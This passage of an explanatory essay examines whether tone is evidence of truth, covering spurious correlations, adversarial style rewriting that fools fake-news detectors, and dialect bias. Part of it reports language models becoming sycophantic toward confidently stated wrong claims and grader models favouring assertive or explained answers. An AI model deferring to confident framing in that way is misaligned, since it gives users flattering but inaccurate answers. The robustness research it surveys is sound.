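for every word. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. "Amazing" usually signals a favourable film review, but a competent speaker knows that it can also appear in sarcasm or after "not". Gardner and colleagues concede that using the word makes sense if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately.

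By this standard, a large collection of claims will contain a great many spurious words. Gardner and colleagues test each word with a statistic that, for two labels, works out as

z = (share with the label − 0.5) ÷ (0.5 ÷ √n)

where *n* is the number of times the word appears. Suppose 53 per cent of 10,000 claims containing "shocking" are false. Then z is 6, which is significant even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. If the word appeared in only 100 claims, z would be 0.6. In both cases, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the test can flag words that are nearly useless as evidence.

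Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats all correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a favourable review, but it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. The verdict also stays the same if "pizza" is replaced with "movie", but changes if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy".

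Eisenstein shows that a word can correlate with a label without affecting it, or affect a label without correlating with it. "Shameless" may be more common in false claims even though deleting it never makes one true. "Not" may be equally common in true and false claims, though inserting it into a true claim makes it false. He concludes that people need knowledge of the subject to tell which correlations threaten a program's reliability. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that treats every attribute correlated with the label as potentially spurious, then tests whether the trained classifier relies on it.

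Few researchers use a formal causal definition of spuriousness. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers in the first round of their survey and found that researchers called a correlation spurious if it was irrelevant to the task, did not generalise, was not one a person would use, or was harmful. Tone can be spurious by one of these standards but not by another, since people readily use it to judge claims even where it does not generalise.

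### Symptoms and by-products

Whether a cue predicts as well in a new setting depends partly on why it was linked to the truth. Veitch and colleagues distinguish cases where the text causes the label, as when readers vote a review helpful because of what it says, from cases where the label causes the text, as when a reviewer who liked a film writes a glowing review.

When a claim is about an event, the event usually comes first and affects the speaker's tone. A woman who saw a bus hit a cyclist sounds afraid because of the accident, much as a patient has a fever because of an infection. People in different towns probably react to accidents in similar ways, so fear may be about equally strong evidence in each town, even if accidents are more common in some.

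Tone is a by-product when something else causes both the wording and the error. The careless publisher made more mistakes and also used more loaded words, but neither habit caused the other. Suppose the two publishers swap styles, so that the careful one words 70 per cent of its claims in loaded language and the careless one 10 per cent, while each stays as accurate as before. Before the swap, loaded claims were false 45 per cent of the time and neutral ones 20 per cent. Afterwards, the figures are 15 and 40 per cent, so the cue has reversed.

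Selection can also create by-products, as it did when people passed on only startling or loaded claims. Veitch and colleagues describe a collection that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict high ratings in the collection, though not among films in general.

Tone can even cause the label if labelers consider it, as when volunteers sorted websites partly by their use of capital letters.

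The causal direction also determines how to check whether a detector depends too much on tone. If the truth causes the text, an invariant detector's scores should be unrelated to tone among true claims, and also among false claims. If the text causes the label, and a common cause links the label to tone, the scores should be unrelated to tone across all claims together. These conditions usually conflict. Suppose half of all claims are false, and 60 per cent of false claims and 20 per cent of true ones are loaded. A perfect detector would flag 75 per cent of loaded claims and 33 per cent of neutral ones. It meets the first condition, because it flags every false claim and no true one regardless of tone, but it fails the second. Making it flag loaded and neutral claims equally often would make it less accurate. In one of their review experiments, Veitch and colleagues found that imposing the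 wrong condition made a model more sensitive to the feature they wanted it to ignore.

### One cue in two feeds

An invented example shows how harmful a reversal in the link between tone and truth can be. In the first feed, gossip sites write most of the false claims, so loaded wording appears in 80 per cent of false claims and 20 per cent of true ones. The second feed is a neighbourhood group during a flood. Frightened residents write most of the true posts and fraudsters posing as officials write most of the false ones, so loaded wording appears in 20 per cent of false posts and 80 per cent of true ones.

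Half the claims in each feed are false. In both feeds, 75 per cent of false claims and 25 per cent of true ones name no source that a reader could look up. Whether a claim names such a source is independent of its tone, both among true claims and among false ones. The table gives the chance that a claim is false.

| Claim | First feed | Second feed | Either feed, ignoring tone |
|---|---|---|---|
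| Loaded, no source | 92% | 43% | 75% |
| Neutral, no source | 43% | 92% | 75% |
| Loaded, source named | 57% | 8% | 25% |
| Neutral, source named | 8% | 57% | 25% |

A reader who ignores tone and accepts only claims with a source is right 75 per cent of the time in both feeds. A program trained on the first feed uses both cues but follows tone when they disagree, because tone has a likelihood ratio of 4 in that feed and sourcing has a ratio of 3. The program is right 80 per cent of the time in the first feed and 20 per cent in the second. Compared with judging by source alone, using tone gains 5 percentage points in the first feed and loses 55 in the second, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 11 in 12 of the claims the program judges come from feeds like the first.

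A test on held-back claims from the first feed would show the gain but not the loss. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a trade-off for regression models in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, which implies that relying on spurious correlations can improve performance on data from the same source as the training data.

### Keeping a cue that might reverse

Ignoring tone in the flood group also wastes information. Someone who knew that loaded posts there were usually true could reverse the rule and be right 80 per cent of the time. Eastwood and colleagues use this kind of argument to support keeping unstable features and relearning how to use them in each new setting.

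They tested this on artificial data with two features. The stable one was right 75 per cent of the time in every setting. The unstable one was right 95 and 70 per cent of the time in the two training settings, but only 10 per cent in the test setting. There, a program trained in the ordinary way was right about 10 per cent of the time, one that used only the stable feature was right 75 per cent, and their method, which relearned the unstable feature, was right 89 per cent.

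The method does not need anyone to check claims in the new setting. It uses the stable feature as a rough guide to the truth and corrects for that feature's known error rate. In the flood group, a reader who counted posts would find that 35 per cent of the loaded ones name no source. Since 75 per cent of false posts and 25 per cent of true ones name no source, the share *p* of loaded posts that are false must satisfy

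0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.35

which gives *p* = 0.2. The reader has learned that loaded posts in this group are mostly true without checking any of them.

The calculation works only if tone and sourcing are unrelated once the truth is known, and a single publisher can break that condition. If one website leaves out its sources and uses loaded words whether or not its claims are true, missing sources and loaded words will tend to appear together, and the calculation will overstate how strongly loaded wording indicates falsehood. Eastwood and colleagues got good results on one artificial dataset that broke the condition. They suggest that weaker conditions may be enough, but they do not know what those conditions are.

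A detector in use on a large platform may have no reliable way to check its setting, for instance when it has to judge a single post from a community where nobody has checked any claims. Without labels, the data may not show which features to trust. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) makes this point about photographs of birds, where the bird's shape is a reliable guide to its species and the background is not, but both help to model the photographs.

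Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work out when unlabelled data is enough to decide whether to use a proxy for an unmeasured cause. Their method learns from past settings which changes in the unlabelled data mean that the proxy has become unreliable, then keeps or drops the proxy in each new setting. But they also prove that if a change in the unmeasured cause and a disturbance of the proxy affect the unlabelled data in the same way, no rule based on that data can choose correctly in both cases.

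Suppose posts about a city's buses suddenly become more alarmed. The alarm deserves more attention than usual if the brakes are failing, and less if a popular website has changed its style. The number of alarmed posts could be the same in both cases. Zuo and Wang say that telling such cases apart requires outside knowledge, such as which changes are likely. Their method also needs past settings in which the proxy failed and a batch of new cases, so it cannot judge a single post.

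Dropping every unstable feature can also make predictions worse. Zuo and Wang compared ways of predicting hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather measurements, treating each day as a separate setting. One method keeps only measurements whose relationship to rentals is the same every day. No measurement qualified, so the method predicted the average every time, with a mean squared error of 47.4. Ordinary regression on all four measurements had an error of 35.1, and their own method 33.8. A method that readjusted the weight of every measurement each day did best, at 30.4. On census income data, the gains from adapting were tiny.

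### Where a probability applies

A program that uses a shortcut may be following Bayes' rule exactly. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, show this for a model that has learned its training data perfectly, when the content of a text and the shortcut are unrelated once the label is known. For false claims and tone, their result is

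log odds of falsehood = log odds from the content + log of the tone's likelihood ratio in the training data

This is the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule, with a likelihood ratio taken from the training data. In the flood group, the program should divide the odds that a post is false by 4 when the post is loaded. The program trained on the first feed multiplies them by 4 instead, so its odds are 16 times too high.

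Matton and colleagues remove the shortcut by having a second language model rewrite the text with each value of the shortcut, then averaging the program's predictions for the different versions. For a post with a named source, the program from the first feed gives 57 per cent for the loaded version and 8 for the neutral one. The average is 32, but the right figure for someone ignoring tone is 25. For a post without a source, the average is 68 and the right figure is 75. A simple average ranks the posts correctly, but its probabilities are too close to 50 per cent. The weights that would correct them depend on the training data, and users generally can't work them out from the finished model and a set of unlabelled texts. Rewriting also discards whatever the tone could have revealed in the new setting.

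So calling a feature "spurious" is a judgement about where a probability applies. The chance that a loaded claim is false always depends on which group of claims it is counted in, which is the reference class problem again. Someone who has followed the first feed for years is right to distrust loaded claims there, but distrusting them equally in the flood group would be a shortcut.

A reader who isn't sure which kind of feed this is can average over the two. With a 90 per cent chance that it resembles the first feed and a 10 per cent chance that it resembles the second, loaded wording should appear in 74 per cent of false claims and 26 per cent of true ones, which lowers its likelihood ratio from 4 to about 2.8. A missing source has a ratio of 3, so the reader should follow the source when the two cues disagree. If both kinds of feed are equally likely, the ratio for loaded wording is 1 and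 the reader should ignore the tone.

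## Automatic detectors, rewritten text and writers who adapt

One way to test whether a detector relies on tone is to change an article's tone, keep its facts, and compare the verdicts. Any difference comes from the wording. Relying on wording isn't always a mistake, as the first of the two invented feeds showed, but wording is a poor cue when people who write false claims can change it at will.

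The test is unreliable if the rewriting changes the facts, as replacing "killed" with "slaughtered" can, because the verdict should then change too. Computer-rewritten text may also differ from ordinary text in ways unrelated to tone, and a detector may fail because of those differences. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) describes a test that needs no rewriting. It sorts existing articles so that, for example, negative wording goes with falsehood in the articles used to train a detector but not in those used to test it.

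### False news in a sober style

*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) describes the best-known rewriting experiment. It used three collections of articles already labelled true or false: political news, celebrity gossip, and a mixture of reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. A large language model rewrote the false articles in the style of a mainstream broadcaster and the true ones in the style of a tabloid.

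All 13 detectors that Wu and colleagues tested did worse on the rewritten articles. The largest fall in F1 was 38 points, from 71 to 33. They call this a 38 per cent decrease, but the detector lost more than half its score. The smallest fall was under 3 points.

Ten of the detectors were trained on labelled articles from the same collection. They lost 3 to 6 points on gossip, 9 to 15 on politics and 13 to 32 on the mixture. Wu and colleagues point out that satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style, so a detector can do well on the mixture by learning those styles. Rewriting the articles then removes most of the cues it learned.

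The test is harsh because it reverses the usual link between style and truth for both true and false articles. Someone spreading false stories would rewrite only their own. But an honest writer may use a lurid style without a computer's help, so both reversals can occur in ordinary use.

### Neutral, cheerful and gloomy versions

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) changed only the sentiment of the political and gossip articles. They expected detectors to associate negative wording with falsehood, so they first made the true articles negative and the false ones positive. One widely used detector's F1 score on the political articles fell from 81 to 60.

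They then made positive, negative and neutral versions of every article and gave them to Llama 3.1, a small language model that had no special training for the task. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how it judged 792 true and 792 false gossip articles.

| Version | True articles called fake | False articles called fake | Likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 34% | 1.7 |
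| Positive | 51% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Negative | 54% | 64% | 1.2 |
| Neutral | 20% | 25% | 1.2 |

The model labelled positive articles fake almost as often as negative ones, contrary to the expectation about negative wording. It labelled 23 per cent of all the neutral versions fake and 59 per cent of the negative ones. That 36-point gap is much larger than the gap between true and false articles, which was never more than 14 points, so the model's labels depended more on an article's tone than on whether it was true.

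Rewriting a false gossip story in a neutral tone would have cut its chance of being labelled fake only from 34 to 25 per cent, because the model missed most false stories anyway. Tone had a bigger effect on true stories, which were two and a half times as likely to be labelled fake if they were emotional.

Some of the extra "fake" verdicts may have been right. A specialist compared 30 rewritten political articles with the originals and found changed facts, mostly altered quotations, in three of the ten negative versions and none of the ten neutral ones.

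### Wrong and still confident

A detector's mistakes do less harm when its confidence in them is low, because a person can then check them. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested whether three language models became less confident when rewriting misled them. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They judged articles from the three collections that Wu and colleagues had used.

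When a rewrite made an article sensational or emotional, the models' accuracy fell to between 58% and 83% of its original value. Objective and neutral rewrites did little harm. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose by at most 0.10 after neutral rewriting and by 0.22 to 0.40 after sensational or emotional rewriting.

The versions that imitated particular publishers reduced accuracy even more, to between 0.56 and 0.69 of its original value. In the worst case, Llama 3's accuracy on the mixture of satire, hoaxes and propaganda fell from 87 to 37 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The models' confidence on that collection stayed near 95 per cent.

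Singh and colleagues suggest that sensational rewriting makes every article read like fake news, and the figures fit this. The models were right on 59 to 89 per cent of the original test articles. Half the articles in each collection were true, so a model that called every rewritten article fake would be right 50 per cent of the time. It would keep between 0.56 and 0.85 of its original accuracy, which is almost exactly the range for sensational and emotional rewrites.

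Singh and colleagues give two caveats. GPT-3.5 did all the rewriting, so its sensational articles may be unusually alike. They also did not test the models on a control task, such as naming each article's topic. If the models did equally badly at that on the rewritten articles, the cause would be the strangeness of the text rather than a reliance on tone when judging truth. They call this the most important experiment still to do.

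They found that neutral rewriting is nearly harmless, but in the study of sentiment it cut Llama 3.1's accuracy on political articles from 74 to 62 per cent. That is a difference of 11 verdicts on only 90 articles. The two studies also asked the question differently and used different rewritten texts, so the size of the effect probably depends on such details.

### Larger and newer models

The models in these experiments are small and date from 2024 or earlier. *MANTIS* (October 2026), a benchmark that includes larger models, separately changes an article's writing style, its emotion, and whether it presents itself as public information or urges people to share it. As in the earlier tests, false articles were rewritten to look respectable and true ones to look lurid. Two people compared 60 rewritten articles with the originals and agreed that 58 kept the factual claims. The table shows accuracy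 on the 90 political articles, where each article accounts for about one percentage point.

| Detector | Original | Style changed | Emotion changed | Call to share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on labelled articles | 90% | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 72% | 56% | 60% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 80% | 63% | 69% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81% | 66% | 63% | 62% |

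The larger and newer models were more accurate on the original articles but lost about as much accuracy when the presentation changed. On gossip, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost only 1 to 2 points, but it had been right only 60 per cent of the time before the change.

The three changes also caused the detectors to misclassify different articles. Among the gossip articles that the small Llama model had classified correctly, it misclassified 41 only when the style changed, 42 only when the emotion changed and 82 only when the call to share changed. A detector that has learned to ignore one of these features may still rely on the others.

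Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested four models that were among the best available early in 2026, though their makers have since released stronger ones. She gave them 1,421 true gossip articles and 379 true articles about public affairs from the same collection. GPT-5.2 called 21 per cent of the gossip fake and 12 per cent of the public affairs news. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 18 and 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and treated the two kinds of article alike. (A low rate of false alarms doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that called everything real would have none.)

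Tone doesn't seem to be the main reason the models labelled gossip articles fake. Lai had 50 of the articles rewritten in the style of hard news. DeepSeek labelled five of them fake before the rewriting and five after, while GPT-5.2 labelled 11 before and 16 after. Common reasons in the models' explanations were that nobody could verify claims about a celebrity's private life, or that entertainment journalism was unreliable.

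The rewriting test was small and the verdicts were unstable. When Lai gave DeepSeek the same prompt again for the 249 true gossip articles it had called fake, its verdict changed on 94. The three corrections and three new errors among 50 articles could easily be due to chance. But if tone had caused the false alarms, rewriting should have removed most of them, and the test would probably have shown that.

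### Claims in a confident voice

Language models also have to judge what their users tell them. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions. They added a right or wrong answer that the user supposedly favoured, in 21 wordings. Whether the user was right or wrong, the models gave more weight to users who said they were very sure than to those who said they were unsure, which was the least persuasive wording of all.

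Saying "we think", as if the model already shared the opinion, had an even larger effect. When the opinion was wrong, this wording cut accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent. Claiming to be an expert made almost no difference.

Confidence was no evidence of accuracy here, because each wording appeared with both right and wrong answers. The word "we" is no evidence at all. Oddly, the models responded to confidence but not to expertise, which in ordinary life should be at least as good a guide.

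Models that grade other models' answers have a similar weakness, according to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). With an ordinary grading method, making one of two answers sound more assertive raised the probability that the grader would choose it by 4 to 11 percentage points. The increase was 8 to 14 points with a method whose rubric rewarded fluency and authority, and at most 2 points with the most resistant method. The size of the effect therefore depends on the grader's instructions as well as the model.

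Persuasive wording may matter less than having an explanation at all. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models that can read both images and text judged answers with and without an explanation. An ordinary, plausible explanation made them reject wrong answers 12.7 points less often, and a deliberately persuasive one 12.5 points less often. But two of the newer commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often when the answers came with an explanation.

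The style of false text that most misleads a language model depends on the question. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, wrote false passages in six styles. Encyclopaedic and scientific styles misled models most when a question required one fact, while news reports and confident language misled them most when it required combining several. A rule that told a model to distrust confident prose would leave it vulnerable to false claims in encyclopaedic or scientific styles.

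### Training on rewritten copies

Developers can train a detector to ignore style by giving it the same article in several styles with the same label. Wu and colleagues added a sober copy and a sensational copy of each training article, and penalised the detector when its predictions for the three versions differed. On rewritten articles from the mixture of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, its F1 was 86, compared with 52 for the same kind of detector trained in the ordinary way.

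Ignoring style didn't make the detector worse on unaltered articles. Its F1 matched the best rival's on politics (88) and gossip (76), and beat it on the mixture by 93 to 84. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on the mixture partly to the test articles coming from publishers that weren't in the training data, so knowing a publisher's style didn't help.

The detector from Wu and colleagues was less protected against rewriting than it seemed. When Tahmasebi and colleagues gave it neutral versions of the gossip articles, it was right 52 per cent of the time, because it called 93 per cent of the true ones fake. Their own detector rewrites every article neutrally, both in training and before classifying it. It was right 79 per cent of the time on the neutral gossip articles, and on unaltered political articles both detectors were right 90 per cent of the time.

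Neutralising every incoming article is slow. *MANTIS* reports a test on Chinese posts in which it took 14 hours on a graphics chip, against 10 minutes for a detector that processes articles unchanged. The *MANTIS* detector instead uses text rewritten in advance, training on each original article together with whichever of six rewritten versions it currently gets most wrong.

The researchers also trained versions of the detector with parts of the method removed. On unaltered political articles, F1 was 93.5 for the version trained on originals and rewritten copies, 93.0 for the one trained only on originals, and 89.3 for the one trained only on rewritten copies. On gossip, the scores were 78.6, 77.7 and 75.2. Adding rewritten copies therefore did not lower F1, but replacing the originals with them lowered it by 3.7 points on politics and 2.5 on gossip. At least one kind of rewriting still overturned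 7.5 per cent of the full detector's correct verdicts on politics and 5 per cent on gossip.

Ignoring tone doesn't give a detector evidence of what happened. After training on English gossip, the *MANTIS* detector classified only 61 per cent of Chinese posts correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A program given only the words "Council raises bus fares by 10 per cent" can't determine whether the council raised them.

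### Checking claims against evidence

If tone stops being evidence once a good argument is available, a detector that can see the evidence should be less sensitive to wording. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested how accurately 11 models could identify whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim. They polished the claims, made them more persuasive or more cautious, or inserted a single word. Most models were no less accurate on the altered claims.

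The wording still had some effect. Cautious versions raised the models' probability that the evidence supported a claim by 2 to 6 points when the evidence did support it and by 2 to 9 points when it didn't. Some of this increase is reasonable, because "about 46.6 per cent" fits more results than "46.6 per cent". People who checked a sample of the rewritten claims thought that 82 per cent kept the original meaning.

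Stable verdicts are useful only if the model can use the evidence to judge claims. The smallest model gave an average probability of 84 per cent to supported claims and 81 per cent to refuted ones. It barely distinguished the two, so a change in wording could do little to make its judgement worse. For the largest Qwen model, the averages were 78 and 20 per cent.

A detector that receives only a passage has to find evidence for itself. Peng and colleagues had models look up the subject of a passage on Wikipedia, write their own account from what they found, and compare it with the passage. With this method, a small Llama model caught 71 per cent of false one-fact passages, up from 18 per cent. Stronger models sometimes did slightly worse. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 93 to 96 per cent of the passages with false dates, compared with 99 per cent before.

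These scores count only the false passages, so a model that called everything false would get 100 per cent. The method could mislabel many true passages without affecting the scores. The test conditions were also favourable, since the claims came from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. For a new rumour about a local bus route, there may be nothing to look up.

### How a cue decays

Writers who know which cues detectors or human readers use can avoid them. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and loaded wording appears in 60 per cent of the false claims and 20 per cent of the true ones. If readers distrust loaded wording, writers of false claims have a reason to drop it. The table shows what happens as they do, if honest writers don't change how they write.

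| Loaded false claims reworded neutrally | False claims still loaded | Likelihood ratio of loaded wording | Loaded claims that are false | Neutral claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3 | 25% | 5% |
| Half | 30% | 1.5 | 14% | 9% |
| Two thirds | 20% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| All | 0% | 0 | 0% | 12% |

When half the loaded false claims have changed, the ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.5. When two thirds have changed, loaded wording is equally common in true and false claims, so it is no longer evidence either way. Beyond that point, a loaded claim is more likely to be true than a neutral one.

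Readers who don't notice the change believe more false claims. Suppose they believe every neutral claim and reject every loaded one. At first they believe 40 of the 100 false claims. After two thirds of the loaded false claims have become neutral, they believe 80, and they still reject the same 180 true claims.

The decay should stop where rewording no longer pays. Suppose half of all claims are false, readers know the current frequencies, and a writer of false claims wants as many believers as possible. If loaded wording reaches 20 per cent more people, which is roughly the boost that Brady and colleagues found for each moral-emotional word in a tweet, writers will reword until both styles win the same number of believers. With *x* as the percentage of false claims that are still loaded, that happens when

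1.2 × 20 ÷ (20 + *x*) = 80 ÷ (180 − *x*)

The fractions are the chances that a loaded claim and a neutral claim are true. The solution is *x* = 26, which leaves loaded wording with a ratio of 1.3. If loaded wording doubled the audience, *x* would be 47 and the ratio 2.3. So the cue keeps some value if writers lose something by giving up loaded wording, and more if they want clicks and don't care whether anybody believes them.

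The rewriting experiments show how detectors would perform if writers of false news adapted, but they don't measure how many writers have. In PolitiFact's archive, the gap in tone narrowed because true statements became gloomier, not because false ones became calmer, so it isn't evidence that writers have adapted either. But adapting is now easy. Singh and colleagues put the cost of rewriting an article at a few cents.

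### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. A neutral tone is close to cheap talk. A costly signal, by contrast, is easier to produce for someone who has the quality it indicates than for someone who doesn't. The American economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 to explain how education could show employers that someone was able.

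Suppose a carefully tailored job application adds $30 to what an applicant can expect to earn. A skilled applicant can write one in an hour and values that hour at $20. A weaker applicant needs two hours, worth $40. Only the skilled applicant will write one, so employers are right to prefer tailored applications. If a computer program then writes them for $1, both applicants will send one. The applications will look as good as before, but employers will no longer be able to use them to tell skilled applicants from weaker ones.

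Naming a witness or document that readers can check can likewise be evidence that a report is accurate, because a liar who names one risks exposure.

### What happened to polished writing

Within a few years, language models made fluent prose easy to produce, which allows a test of this prediction outside the news. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price, and measured how closely each proposal fitted the job advertisement. Before language models were common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250.

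Employers had good reason to pay for tailored proposals, which took more effort to write, because workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

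Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the earlier market to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The simulation assumes a complete loss of the signal, so it doesn't measure what has happened on the site.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They scored the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and used publication in a journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers that people seemed to have written themselves, but with a lower chance among papers that showed signs of help from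 a language model.

The researchers also found the pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, and when they measured promotional language instead of complexity. An editor who had learned to associate sophisticated prose with good work would therefore have misjudged the AI-assisted papers.

Easy imitation doesn't explain the reversal, because if everyone could produce complex prose with little effort, it should stop predicting quality, not start predicting poor quality. Perhaps authors with weak results rely more on AI. The detection method could also contribute. Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI in the abstracts, and say that their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit AI-generated text. If those authors are also the more careful scientists, their papers are classified as human-written, and the AI-assisted group contains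 a larger share of careless work than it would if detection were accurate.

The study shows the same cue pointing in opposite directions in two groups that an editor can't reliably tell apart. It can't show that language models caused the change, and its papers date from before mid-2024, when the models wrote worse than they do now.

Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors who can no longer judge by the prose to rely more on an author's reputation and institution, but these may be a poor guide. Galdin and Silbert estimate that on Freelancer.com, everything employers could see about a worker apart from their writing, including their reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

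## When tone stands in for who is speaking

A writer with a language model can change the tone of an article in seconds, but people talking to a police officer, a judge or a landlord mostly talk as they always have. Their wording depends partly on their dialect, class, schooling, first language and gender, and on how upset they are. A listener who judges a claim by its tone may therefore be judging the speaker's social group.

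Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, retell the biblical story of a river crossing where soldiers from Gilead made each traveller say "shibboleth". Their enemies' dialect had no *sh* sound, so the soldiers killed anyone who said "sibboleth". The pronunciation was good evidence of where a man came from, but not of whether he was telling the truth about anything else.

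### How closely register follows group

Some ways of speaking are only a weak sign of a speaker's group. Women hedge slightly more than men in job interviews. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men. If men and women spoke the same number of words, a listener who guessed from one hedge that the speaker was a woman would be right 52 per cent of the time.

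Dialect is a much stronger sign of who is speaking. In a 1999 experiment that Abdullah and Orji describe, one speaker telephoned landlords in Standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly white areas, landlords granted far fewer appointments when the caller didn't use the standard dialect. Dialect also affects the internal states of language models. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine models the same reasoning questions in standard and African American English. A simple statistical classifier could identify the version from a model's internal state at least 99 per cent of the time.

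A penalty for hedging hurts women as a group only slightly more than men, while a penalty for dialect falls almost entirely on the people who speak it. A writer's first language can matter in the same way. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), seven programs for detecting AI-generated text wrongly flagged a large proportion of English-test essays by Chinese students but rarely flagged the work of native speakers.

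### Two equally truthful groups

Suppose a council gets 1,000 claims from each of two neighbourhoods, Hillside and Riverside, and 100 from each are false. Riverside people are just as truthful as Hillside people, but they use strong language more freely.

| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| True claims with loaded wording | 180 of 900 (20%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| False claims with loaded wording | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
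| Likelihood ratio of loaded wording | 3 | 1.3 |
| Share of loaded claims that are false | 25% | 13% |
| Share of neutral claims that are false | 5% | 5% |

A clerk who learned the job in Hillside might dismiss every loaded claim. She would then dismiss 20 per cent of Hillside's true claims and 60 per cent of Riverside's, three times as many. She would judge 78 per cent of Hillside's claims correctly but only 44 per cent of Riverside's. (If she believed everybody, she would be right 90 per cent of the time in both places.)

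She might not discover the mistake from her records. If she follows up only the claims she believes, she will find that 5 per cent are false in each neighbourhood, and may conclude that her rule works equally well for both.

### What fairness could require

One possible standard is equal error rates. The clerk should wrongly dismiss the same share of true claims from each neighbourhood, and wrongly believe the same share of false ones:

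P(dismissed | true, Hillside) = P(dismissed | true, Riverside)

P(believed | false, Hillside) = P(believed | false, Riverside)

Her rule leads her to dismiss 20 per cent of true claims from Hillside and 60 per cent of those from Riverside, and to believe 40 per cent of false claims from Hillside and 20 per cent of those from Riverside.

Another standard is calibration within each group. If the clerk gives some claims a 25 per cent chance of being false, a quarter of those from each neighbourhood should be false. She can't meet this standard by treating all loaded claims alike. Across both neighbourhoods, 140 of the 860 loaded claims are false, or 16 per cent. That rate is too low for Hillside and too high for Riverside.

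She can calibrate her estimates by using each neighbourhood's own figures, but her error rates will still differ between the two when she acts on them. If she investigates every claim with more than a 10 per cent chance of being false, she will investigate all the loaded ones, including 20 per cent of Hillside's true claims and 60 per cent of Riverside's. If she raises the threshold to 20 per cent, she will investigate only Hillside's loaded claims and miss every false claim from Riverside.

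Computer scientists have proved that the two standards generally conflict when one group makes more false claims than the other. Here the groups are equally truthful, and the standards conflict because tone is weaker evidence in Riverside. The clerk could equalise her error rates by ignoring tone. She could also dismiss half of Hillside's neutral claims at random, but then she would reject another 360 true claims.

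Using each neighbourhood's own figures spreads suspicion more evenly over honest people. If the clerk treats all loaded claims alike, she gives true claims an average 7.5 per cent chance of being false if they come from Hillside and 11.9 per cent if they come from Riverside. With separate figures, the averages are 9.2 and 9.8 per cent. But she has to know where a speaker lives and judge the same words differently based on that, which many people would consider unfair in itself. Knowing how the particular speaker usually talks would be better.

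### Complainants who don't sound upset

Listeners don't always prefer calm speakers. Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants*, combined 20 studies of 3,128 criminal justice professionals, members of the public and mock jurors. Participants found distressed complainants more credible than those who controlled their emotions. The effect was small to moderate, and a few studies of male complainants have not found it.

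Nitschke and colleagues say that emotional demeanour is unrelated to whether a witness is honest or accurate. If so, its likelihood ratio is 1 and a juror should ignore it. A witness who phones a radio station minutes after an accident is different because the shock is recent, whereas a complainant in court may be describing something that happened long ago and that she has already described many times. Nitschke told the University of Queensland (2019) that many complainants don't become distressed when giving evidence, and suggested that judgements based on emotion might help explain why so many rape cases fail. The studies measured credibility rather than the outcomes of real cases, so they didn't test that suggestion.

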